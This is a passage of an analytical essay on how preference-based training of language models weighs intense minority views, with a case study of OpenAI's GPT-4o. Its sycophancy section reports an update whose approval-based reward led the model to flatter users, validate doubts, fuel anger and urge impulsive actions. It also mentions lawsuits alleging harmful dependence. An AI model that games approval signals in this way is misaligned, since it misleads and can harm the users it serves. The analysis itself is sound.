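When people choose erratically, their choices reflect intensity fairly well and B wins. When they never make mistakes, the comparisons become a headcount.

At β = 5, the keen minority still has much more influence than it would in a headcount. If the signal is measured by how far each group's choices depart from 50/50, the minority supplies 47% of it, an amplification ratio of 4.7. The ratio would be 6.9 if intensity counted in full. B would need the support of about 11% of users to win half the comparisons, although it gives the greater average benefit once about 5% support it.

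The formula may also be wrong about how people choose. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that almost everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The choices are equally consistent, but the second matters far more. If the 90% in the example found A slightly but clearly better, they might pick it every time, and A would win 90% of comparisons however strongly the minority felt.

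The formula also doesn't account for why people care. Suppose A is a respectful answer to a question about a religious group and B is an insulting one that a tenth of users badly want. A wins 50.7% of comparisons. Now suppose A is the insulting answer, and most users find it slightly funnier while a tenth find it appalling. A wins by the same margin. Compression stops an intense prejudice from winning in the first case and an intense moral objection from winning in the second.

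### How much average benefit training can lose

In the example, a model that always gave A would deliver less than half the best possible average benefit. Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss by a training method's *distortion*, which is the best possible average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, calculated for the population of users that makes this ratio largest. A method with a distortion of 1 delivers the best possible average benefit for every population.

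They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β/2 × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The proof relies on a population much like the one in the example. Suppose a minority of 11.2% gets a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other, while everyone else gets 0.05 from every answer except the special one. Each answer then wins half of its comparisons against every other, so the data look like coin tosses and contain no clue about which answer is special. With many answers to choose from, any method will usually miss the special one, although it gives 2.5 times the average benefit of the others. Collecting more comparisons does not help, as long as each comes from a new user.

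Standard training cannot guarantee even this much. With unlimited data and no limits on its scores, the reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues explain that this favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that attract both strong support and strong opposition, as an abolitionist answer clearly would have in the 1830s.

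An answer's ranking also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose X beats Y in 60% of comparisons and Z in 55%, while Y beats Z in 70%. X has the highest average win rate, 57.5% against 55% for Y. If the data also include eight paraphrases of Z, Y's average rises to 67% and X's falls to 55.5%, so Y ranks first even though nobody has changed their mind. Repeated answers can change the result of training, much as repeated letters can change a complaint count.

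Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time, rather than giving each answer a single score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion exactly matches the lower bound, so no method can guarantee less. For standard training without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, they prove only that distortion at β = 5 is between 2.5 and 6.4. At high values of β, the worst case for standard training is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning. But Nash learning would not have helped the minority in the example, because A wins 50.7% of comparisons, so the model would always give A.

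Standard training can do much worse when the model has to stay close to its starting point, and in Gölz and colleagues' proof the majority loses out. In a version of their example with β = 5, 97.5% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer C, 0.2 from A and 0 from B, while the other 2.5% get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. Suppose nearly all comparisons are against C, but the starting model almost never writes C, so training can only shift it between A and B. B beats C slightly more often than A does (3.1% versus 3.0% of the time) because B's few supporters nearly always choose it. Training therefore favours B, although A gives nearly eight times the average benefit. The loss can grow exponentially with β.

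*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the earlier paper, shows that this exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model tends to write. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply studies a version of RLHF that limits extreme reward scores. In a representative case, the distortion of this version is roughly proportional to β times a measure of the mismatch. Without a mismatch, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. According to the paper's lay summary, RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

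This is a good answer to the claim that RLHF is hopeless for a diverse public, and it gives companies a reason to collect comparisons of responses their own model writes. But the lower bound still applies. Even the best possible guarantee at β = 5 allows training to deliver only 40% of the achievable benefit, and A still wins in the 90-to-10 example. Both papers also evaluate training by average benefit, and neither measures how well it protects minorities.

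### What disappears when annotators' ratings are merged

Several people often judge the same answers, and many companies merge their judgments by majority vote before training. If enough people compared A and B in the example, A's 50.7% would become 100% in the training data, and the reward model could not learn that the split was close.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how much the method of merging people's ratings matters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who gave 27,375 ratings of answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed on roughly 85% of the answers. The researchers then trained seven language models to be less toxic, using the same toxicity ratings merged in five different ways.

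| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one rating per answer, as majority voting does, so the larger amount of data is probably not the main reason for the improvement. Averaging gives strong dissent some weight. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1, but the average rounds to 2. The unanimous ratings probably did badly because there were so few of them.

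Lower toxicity doesn't show that the trained models reflected dissenters' views, though, and another language model scored the toxicity. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than those trained on men's.

Averages can also hide disagreement. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the preference dataset HelpSteer2 originally included only the mean of five annotators' scores. A mean of 3 could come from five 3s, or from two 1s, one 3 and two 5s. The dataset's creators later released the individual scores.

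*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that three annotators had each classified as hateful, offensive or neither. It acknowledges that a 2–1 split could reflect a difference in values or a mistake, such as misreading the post. It hypothesizes that merging annotators' judgments also makes reward models overconfident about contested answers.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. Three people judged each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted. In one of their examples, Malaysia's independence could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

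Chance alone could explain the 79%. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted each one independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study shows that picking one winner discards acceptable answers, but the 79% is poor evidence that groups of Malaysians share distinct points of view. The discarded answers also had majority support, which a vocal moral minority's answer usually would not.

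### What models leave out of public comments

Language models also summarise what people tell governments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least seven US federal agencies use AI tools to help analyse public comments on proposed rules. If an official reads only the summary, an objection that the model leaves out won't influence that official's decision.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the most direct test of whether minority opinions survive summarization. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and 4,500 human judgments of model-written summaries. They trained a scoring model on the judgments and used it to rate summaries by 18 language models. For two of the questions, they collected another 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans.

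Summaries represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also identified unusual opinions automatically and found gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When they chose people at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so group size does not explain the pattern.

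The gaps are consistent but small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with individual human judgments (a correlation of about 0.48). Some gap is unavoidable when a short summary gives each opinion space in proportion to its support. Many of the self-described minority were also not much like campaigners. One wrote that they weren't sure whether tariffs would help and wanted more data.

A model can also count objections correctly but miss the reasons for them. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept federal food assistance. The models were 93–96% accurate at telling support from opposition, but they sorted the arguments very differently from one another. Two found more than 230 themes on average, and the others found around 140 to 160. Different models' lists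 of themes shared only 3% of their labels on average, partly because the models worded the same ideas differently.

The researchers then gave the models 17 categories devised by human experts. The deepest disagreements disappeared, but Najera and colleagues think the categories hid them instead of resolving them. In a smaller test with 40 comments, a human reader often revised the labels to describe arguments in ways that none of the models had. An agency that checked only whether its model could tell support from opposition would miss these problems.

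Models have a different bias when they write their own feedback on proposed rules. Spangher and colleagues compared model-written feedback with real comments from a collection of 42.3 million. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched points that people had made. Most models agreed most often with government commenters, matching up to 68% of their claims, and least often with labour unions, matching as few as 26%. The models also rarely argued from personal experience. The study did not test summaries, but its results are a reason not to let a model stand in for people who haven't commented.

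### Remedies and people who object on others' behalf

The table shows what several remedies would do in the 90-to-10 example if training worked perfectly and users cared only about the answers they themselves receive.

| Method | What the model gives | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training or Nash learning | A | 0.045 |
| Accurate strength ratings | B | 0.100 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | A 95% of the time, B 5% | 0.048 |
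| Personalisation | A to the 90%, B to the 10% | 0.145 |

**Strength ratings** directly address compression. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, Whitfill and Slocum had five people say how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. This took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. A model trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices, which is expected because the second model never saw payments. Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on yes-or-no ratings.

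People who object to how others are treated would gain influence from such ratings, but so would anyone who passionately favours the mistreatment. People could also exaggerate. In the example, A wins again if its supporters report a strength above 0.11 instead of 0.05. Whitfill and Slocum rescale each person's payments to have the same spread. This limits how much people can exaggerate across all their answers but, like equal credits in quadratic voting, hides differences in how much they care overall.

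Designers could instead infer strength of feeling from behaviour. Halpern and colleagues describe research that uses response times or asks each person for two comparisons. With only one comparison per person, designers cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50–50 result. If the same people answered the same question twice, those who didn't care would contradict themselves half the time, while those with strong views would almost never do so.

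**Protecting the worst-off group** barely helps the minority in the example. The mild majority gets at most 0.05 from any answer, so it counts as the worse-off group unless the model gives A 95% of the time. If the rule instead compared each group's benefit with the most that group could get, the model would give each answer half the time.

The list of groups also matters. If it includes only people who rate answers, the rule might protect the reformers but not the people they are worried about. In the invented population from earlier, with everyone's strength divided by 50 to fit the scale from 0 to 1 and β = 5, an answer in favour of reform wins 46% of comparisons among the original 100 people, and 55% once the 20 excluded people take part. Asking the excluded people would be enough for the answer to win, even with ordinary comparisons.

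**Personalisation** gives different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning's guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Smaller groups need more data. A group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

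Personalisation works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. But if the 10% in the example object to insults about a religious group, giving them polite answers still leaves the other 90% seeing the insults. A reformer whose benefit depends entirely on what other users see would gain nothing, and the average benefit would fall back to 0.045. A personalised chatbot in 1835 could have written abolitionist answers for Garrison and proslavery ones for Hammond, and might have satisfied both.

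In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) acknowledges that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles and lock in their existing values. She proposes letting models adapt to each user within safety limits that apply to everyone. Those limits matter more than personalisation for people who object to how others are treated, because a rule against insulting the religious group would change the answers that the other 90% receive. The company would still have to decide whose objections justify a limit.

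## ChatGPT's user ratings and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each rating applies to a single answer rather than a pair but, like a pairwise comparison, it does not record how strongly the user felt. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, added a training signal based on these ratings to GPT-4o, then its default model, and withdrew the resulting version within days. In August the company removed GPT-4o altogether, and a small group of devoted users campaigned to get it back.

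### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the first problem arose. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers, for instance on whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and the result depends on the weight of each signal. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

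OpenAI has not published the weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.70 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.65, while 60% of raters approve of the frank answer and 70% approve of the flattering one.

| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 1.06 | 1.07 |

With the higher weight, training favours flattery, although the main signal still prefers frankness and nobody need feel strongly about either answer.

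Harmful answers can also earn thumbs-up ratings. According to OpenAI, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A man who wants to be told to cut off his family may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that does so, and his family can't rate that answer.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which answers users prefer, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. The automated evaluations also looked good, though none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, even though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI launched anyway because of users' positive signals, and later said this was "the wrong call".

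The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that the model had become fawning, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It is unclear how much the public complaints contributed to this decision. OpenAI says it monitored usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked everyone who had spoken up. Neither account gives the number of complaints or thumbs ratings, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the people who complained were almost certainly a tiny fraction.

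The content of the complaints probably mattered more than their number. Anyone could read the conversations users posted and see that the praise was absurd, and OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. The complaints also matched what some testers had noticed. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns like the testers' block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions.

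### Removed, restored and removed again

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "ok, we hear you all on 4o." He said the company would watch how many people used the model to decide when to retire it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. According to the Daily Dot, Altman also said that removing old models suddenly had been a mistake. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, and the campaigners were not asking for it back, though critics also considered other versions of GPT-4o too agreeable.

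The dispute continued after the restoration. In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

A petition against retiring GPT-4o gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026). During a live podcast, a host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* describes letters to investors such as Microsoft and organised protest even in China, where people need special software to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI went ahead on the planned date, though according to its help pages, business and education customers could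 still use GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

### A tenth of a percent

OpenAI (2026) defended retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but did not give the total number of users behind that percentage. BBC News and Quiroz-Gutierrez both estimated that this meant about 100,000 people by assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million users, weekly in one article and daily in the other. The weekly figure looks much too low, since OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers.

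| What the 0.1% may be a share of | People choosing GPT-4o each day | 20,000 signatures as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 2% |
| 100 million users, as the press assumed | 100,000 | 20% |
| 50 million subscribers | 50,000 | 40% |

The first row is probably too high, because fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week. But if OpenAI did divide by all its users, the 0.1% understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. Only paying customers could, and 900,000 people would be 1.8% of consumer subscribers. The percentage also misses anyone who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week.

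The campaign was far more visible than one would expect from the 0.1% figure. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. They had 58.4 million views and came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts and 9,300 views per account. Even on the lowest estimate in the table, eight times as many people chose GPT-4o each day as ever posted under the hashtag.

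The campaigners' amplification ratio is their share of all feedback about ChatGPT's models divided by their share of users. Nobody has measured their share of the feedback. If they were 0.1% of users and sent 10% of the feedback, their ratio would be 100, similar to that of the American antislavery petitioners.

### Work, attachment and rights

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 English-language posts from the first wave of protest, written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. As in other complaint channels, a few people were very active. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. Two researchers read every post and labelled its content, and used keyword searches to find posts about rights.

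Wu's larger collection covers 38 languages and the whole campaign. The language model GPT-4o mini labelled the posts and marked 57,419 of them as clear enough to classify. The next table gives shares of all posts for Lai, but only of classifiable posts for Wu.

| Subject | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Work and other practical support | 13% (192 posts) | 5% (2,597) |
| Attachment and trust | 27% (402) | 15% (8,403) |
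| Rights and choice | about 16% (232) | 12% (6,691) |

The categories overlap, and the two studies defined them differently, so Wu's lower figures do not show that attachment faded over time. Wu also counted only explicit reasons, and 60% of classifiable posts gave none.

The 13% figure for work in Lai's study is probably too high because it includes posts about feeling validated or understood, which the study grouped with practical dependence. Only 55 posts (3.7%) received the label for productivity and automated tasks. One person who depended on GPT-4o for work described it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

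Of the posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed" on users, 52% mentioned rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Only 31 posts used such language, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Lai interprets the difference as a sign that losing the choice turned private disappointment into collective protest.

Wu also recorded what people demanded. About 22% of classifiable posts asked OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, and 20% asked it to keep or restore GPT-4o. Fewer than 1% wanted compensation or another specific remedy. These figures are provisional. One person and five language models have checked the reasons people gave in a sample of 200 posts, with moderate to fairly good agreement, but nobody has yet checked the demands in the same way.

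Both studies include only people who chose to use a campaign hashtag. Elsewhere, people often complained about quality. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a writer who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp criticism of fiction. The writer found that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes an English-speaking user who thought the new version reasoned badly and a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

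### Testing whether the newer models had less empathy

Many campaigners said that newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by sending identical scripted messages to three OpenAI models. The 14 scenarios included a person having panic attacks and a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the chatbot. The researchers ran each ten-message conversation five times with each model, which produced 2,100 replies. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 10.

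| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the differences on the other two measures were. The newer models were better at noticing danger and somewhat more likely to give advice they should have left to a professional. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

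Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so people remembered its best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it had no comparable following. The researchers attribute this to how few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which is plausible but untested.

The study is weak evidence against what the campaigners said. It tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5, whereas the campaigners mostly compared GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 and later GPT-5.2. The scripted conversations also lacked the months of shared history that many users valued. No human rated the replies, and the scoring system belongs to a company that one of the researchers founded. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, so the test may have been too easy to reveal differences between them.

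A user can also dislike the tone of a reply that scores well for empathy. OpenAI accepted that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The results cast some doubt on the claim that newer models handle distress worse, but they are weaker evidence that the campaigners imagined the change.

### A serious grievance or a sign of dependence

BBC News heard from 41 people who were mourning GPT-4o. Twelve said it had helped with learning disabilities, autism or ADHD in a way that other chatbots could not. A woman with severe dyslexia used it to read labels in shops, and a woman with face blindness used it to keep track of characters in films. Rae, a divorced mother of four who called her chatbot companion her husband, said it had encouraged her to contact her mother and sister after years of silence. Losing this kind of help is a real harm, even if outsiders find the relationship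 strange.

The campaigners also objected to how OpenAI had treated them. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking promises about how long the model would last and of failing to give "plenty of notice". OpenAI made its final announcement 15 days before withdrawing the model. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* reports that one developer shared a joke invitation to a funeral for the model. Customers can reasonably resent short notice and mockery whether or not their attachment to the product is healthy.

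But the strength of that attachment may be a warning sign. BBC News counts at least nine American lawsuits over GPT-4o, two of which accuse it of coaching teenagers into suicide. OpenAI has listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. Gizmodo argued that OpenAI did not owe anyone continued access for unhealthy use, and that it had exploited vulnerable people by letting them become so attached.

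The April update strengthens this argument. Training that rewards answers that please people may also produce a model that people find very hard to give up. If so, their protests partly reflect how well the training worked. Nothing similar was true of the antislavery petitioners. The protests may also leave out the people with the worst experiences, since families suing over a death have little reason to post under #keep4o.

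Even so, dependence is a poor reason to ignore the campaigners, because dependent users may suffer most if the model is suddenly withdrawn. Etienne Brisson, who founded a support group for people with AI-related mental health problems, hoped that retiring GPT-4o would reduce harm but also expected a new wave of grieving people to seek help. He added that some people have a healthy relationship with their chatbots. Strong feeling was therefore a reasonable guide to how much the loss would hurt, but not to whether GPT-4o had been good for the people who loved it. Judging that would require following users' health over time.

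### What the protests won

The August protests won paying users about six more months with GPT-4o. OpenAI also says that their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. But OpenAI still retired GPT-4o in February, even though Wu found more posts around the retirement than in August. This suggests that the number of complaints did not decide the outcome.

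In August, OpenAI had just surprised paying customers, who could cancel, and it could easily calm them by restoring an option. By February, it could point to newer models that it considered good enough and to figures showing that most people had moved to them. This explanation fits OpenAI's public statements, but the company has not disclosed how it weighed protests, cancellations, safety concerns and the cost of running an old model.

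Usage figures have an advantage over complaint counts because they count each user once, however often that user posts. But OpenAI had influenced the figures by making a newer model the default and offering GPT-4o only to subscribers. The figures show how many people kept choosing GPT-4o under those conditions, and some free users might have chosen it too if they could.

The campaign was mainly a dispute over a product, which limits the comparison with moral reform. Most campaigners wanted to keep a service they used, whereas the abolitionists mostly petitioned on behalf of other people. But about 6% of the posts that Wu classified made broader claims about the rights, welfare or moral status of humans or AI. If AI models have interests, a campaign for the model's own sake would be a closer parallel, because the model would be an excluded party.

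## Whether strong feeling is evidence of being right

The GPT-4o campaigners' strong feelings did not settle whether OpenAI was wrong to retire the model. The problem is clearer in disputes about slavery and segregation, where people on both sides felt strongly but could not all be right.

Strong feeling is evidence that a cause is right only if it is more common among right causes than among wrong ones. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 unpopular causes were right, and that supporters felt strongly about 90% of the right causes and 80% of the wrong ones.

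| | Right causes | Wrong causes | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unpopular causes | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Supporters feel strongly | 90 | 720 | 11% |
| Supporters are lukewarm | 10 | 180 | 5% |

Learning that a cause has passionate supporters therefore raises the probability that it is right only from 10% to 11%. Learning that its supporters are lukewarm would be more informative, because the probability would fall by almost half. The general rule is

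odds after = odds before × (rate of strong feeling in right causes / rate in wrong causes)

In the example, multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 90/80 gives odds of 1 to 8, so the probability rises from 10% to about 11%. If supporters felt strongly about only 30% of wrong causes, the same observation would raise it to 25%.

These rates are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones without first deciding which causes were right. But the rate among wrong causes is probably high, because an unpopular cause with half-hearted supporters rarely lasts long enough for anyone to hear of it. Complaint channels make the problem worse because most people who bother to write already feel strongly, so an official learns little more from a complaint's furious tone.

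Sacrifice by people with nothing to gain may be better evidence. Money helps to explain why slaveholders felt strongly, but not why abolitionists did. People also make such sacrifices for wrong causes, though, and terrorists have died for causes that could not have made them richer. If supporters made such sacrifices for 45% of right causes and 20% of wrong ones, seeing them would double the probability that a cause is right from 10% to 20%, so four out of five of these causes would still be wrong.

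### The minorities people remember

Most people can name several small groups that everyone once despised and later admired, but far fewer that everyone despised and then forgot. Suppose people today remember 60 of the 90 right causes with passionate supporters, but only 30 of the 720 wrong ones. Then two-thirds of the passionate minorities they remember were right, compared with 11% of all passionate minorities.

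Segregationists founded White America, Inc., one of the forgotten groups, in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, in March 1955 to keep Black children out of white schools. The history *White Citizens Council Resistance to Desegregation* calls it "ineffective but noisy". Anyone who judges vocal minorities by the famous ones will leave out groups like this.

CNN (2022) concludes from the change in Martin Luther King Jr.'s reputation that the fight for civil rights is often unpopular at the time and becomes popular only later. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that an unpopular movement today will probably turn out to be right. CNN's claim is about causes we already consider just, whereas someone reading a pile of angry letters doesn't yet know which causes are just.

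Winning also affects which causes people consider right. Children grow up with the winning side's values and learn its version of the dispute at school. Later approval is therefore an imperfect test of whether a cause was right, but it still has some value because people sometimes turn against causes that won. Campaigners against alcohol got Prohibition into the US Constitution in 1919, and the country repealed it 14 years later.

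### Moral conviction on both sides of an issue

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on moral conviction, the feeling that one's position on an issue is a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or convenience. Researchers usually measure it with questions such as how much a person's feelings about abortion are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions", answered on a scale from 1 to 5. They let participants decide which issues are moral, because one person may see abortion as a moral question and another as a practical one.

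Moral convictions feel like facts to the people who hold them. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* compares the feeling to knowing that 2 + 2 = 4. Across 21 issues in three studies, people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to think their position was objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and applied in all times and cultures (0.44).

People on opposite sides of an issue can both have strong moral convictions. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld states' power to allow physician-assisted suicide. Opponents with strong moral convictions considered the decision unfair and not binding, while supporters with strong moral convictions considered it fair and binding. These convictions predicted people's reactions better than their earlier opinion of the court did. *Promoting or Opposing Social Change* links moral conviction to protest both for and against the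 rights of unmarried couples.

Conviction also makes people more likely to act. Skitka and colleagues describe an analysis of 40 issues and 39,085 cases in which people with stronger convictions were more likely to vote or campaign. The link was equally strong on the political left and right. *Social movements and collective behavior* reports another analysis, of 36 studies and 24,708 people, that found a correlation of 0.36 between protest and moral conviction or a sense of obligation.

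None of these researchers sorted causes into right and wrong, so their results cannot replace the invented 90% and 80%. But the results suggest that the two rates are close, because the left and right take opposite sides on many issues and conviction seems to move both sides to act about equally.

A moral minority may need conviction to survive. People usually conform when everyone around them disagrees, but Skitka and colleagues report that those with strong moral convictions resist this pressure, even when they have to dissent in public. An abolitionist without this resistance would probably have given up in 1835. But the same resistance also makes it harder for friends to correct people who are wrong.

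Moral conviction can also make people care less about fair procedures. In one experiment, participants read about a criminal defendant who died. Those who were sure of his guilt thought his death equally fair whether a court had executed him after a trial or vigilantes had killed him before the trial. In another, people were more likely to steal the researchers' pen after reading about a legal decision that violated their convictions. Skitka, in *The Social and Political Implications of Moral Conviction*, calls such findings both "reassuring" and "terrifying", because conviction can help people disobey a malevolent authority but can also motivate terrorism.

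Skitka and colleagues report that strong emotions predict increases in conviction more reliably than beliefs about harm do. Growing conviction is therefore weaker evidence of being right than it would be if it usually came from discovering that something does harm. People can also come to see an issue as moral by connecting it with something they already believe, as when someone who thinks killing is wrong starts to apply that belief to eating meat. This is much closer to following an argument, but the evidence that it strengthens conviction is less consistent.

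### How persistence can work without truth

A small group may win people over simply by repeating itself. In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici and his colleagues tested this by showing blue slides to groups of six people and asking them to name the colour. Two people in each group were working for the researchers and called some or all of the slides green.

*Moscovici et al. (1969) Influence of a Consistent Minority*, a summary of the experiment, reports 172 participants and 36 slides. When the two actors called every slide green, the other participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time, or for about three slides each. When the actors called only 24 of the slides green, the figure fell to 1.25%, or about one slide for every two people. In groups without actors, almost everyone called the slides blue.

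More than nine in ten answers remained correct even with the consistent minority, so the effect was small. But all of the movement was towards a false answer, and the minority's consistency caused it. A colour discrimination test afterwards suggested that some participants had shifted their idea of where blue ends and green begins.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) later found a much larger effect in a task with no correct answer. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and asked both to name a face in a picture. They earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

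The researchers then added people who always used a different name, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where these committed people made up less than 25% of the total, an average of 6% of the others had adopted the new name by the end. Where they made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. At 31%, everyone did. In one pair of groups, one additional committed person made the difference between failure and success.

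The new name was no better than the old one. Participants switched because they kept meeting people who used the new one and would lose money if they failed to match them. Moral disputes are different, since slaveholders would not have freed anyone just to match a stranger's answer. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that people who are emotionally committed to existing behaviour can resist change more, and they don't expect the 25% threshold to be universal.

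Centola and colleagues' model assumes that people respond to what they have encountered recently. A channel that amplifies a group might therefore help it reach a tipping point with far fewer members. If 5% of users wrote a quarter of the posts that everyone saw, an amplification ratio of 5, readers would see that group's message about as often as participants met the new name in the successful groups. The experiment did not test this. Centola and colleagues warn that governments could exploit the effect by paying people to post, and those people would not need to believe what they wrote.

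### Civil rights protesters and segregationists

In 1961 Black and white activists known as the Freedom Riders rode buses into the South to challenge segregation at bus stations. Mobs beat them, and most Americans with an opinion disapproved of what they were doing. The last poll in the next table is from Pew Research Center's *How public attitudes toward Martin Luther King Jr. have changed* (2023), and the others are from Roper Center's *iPOLL Search Results*.

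| Date | Question | Favourable answer | Unfavourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | What the Freedom Riders were doing | 22% | 61% |
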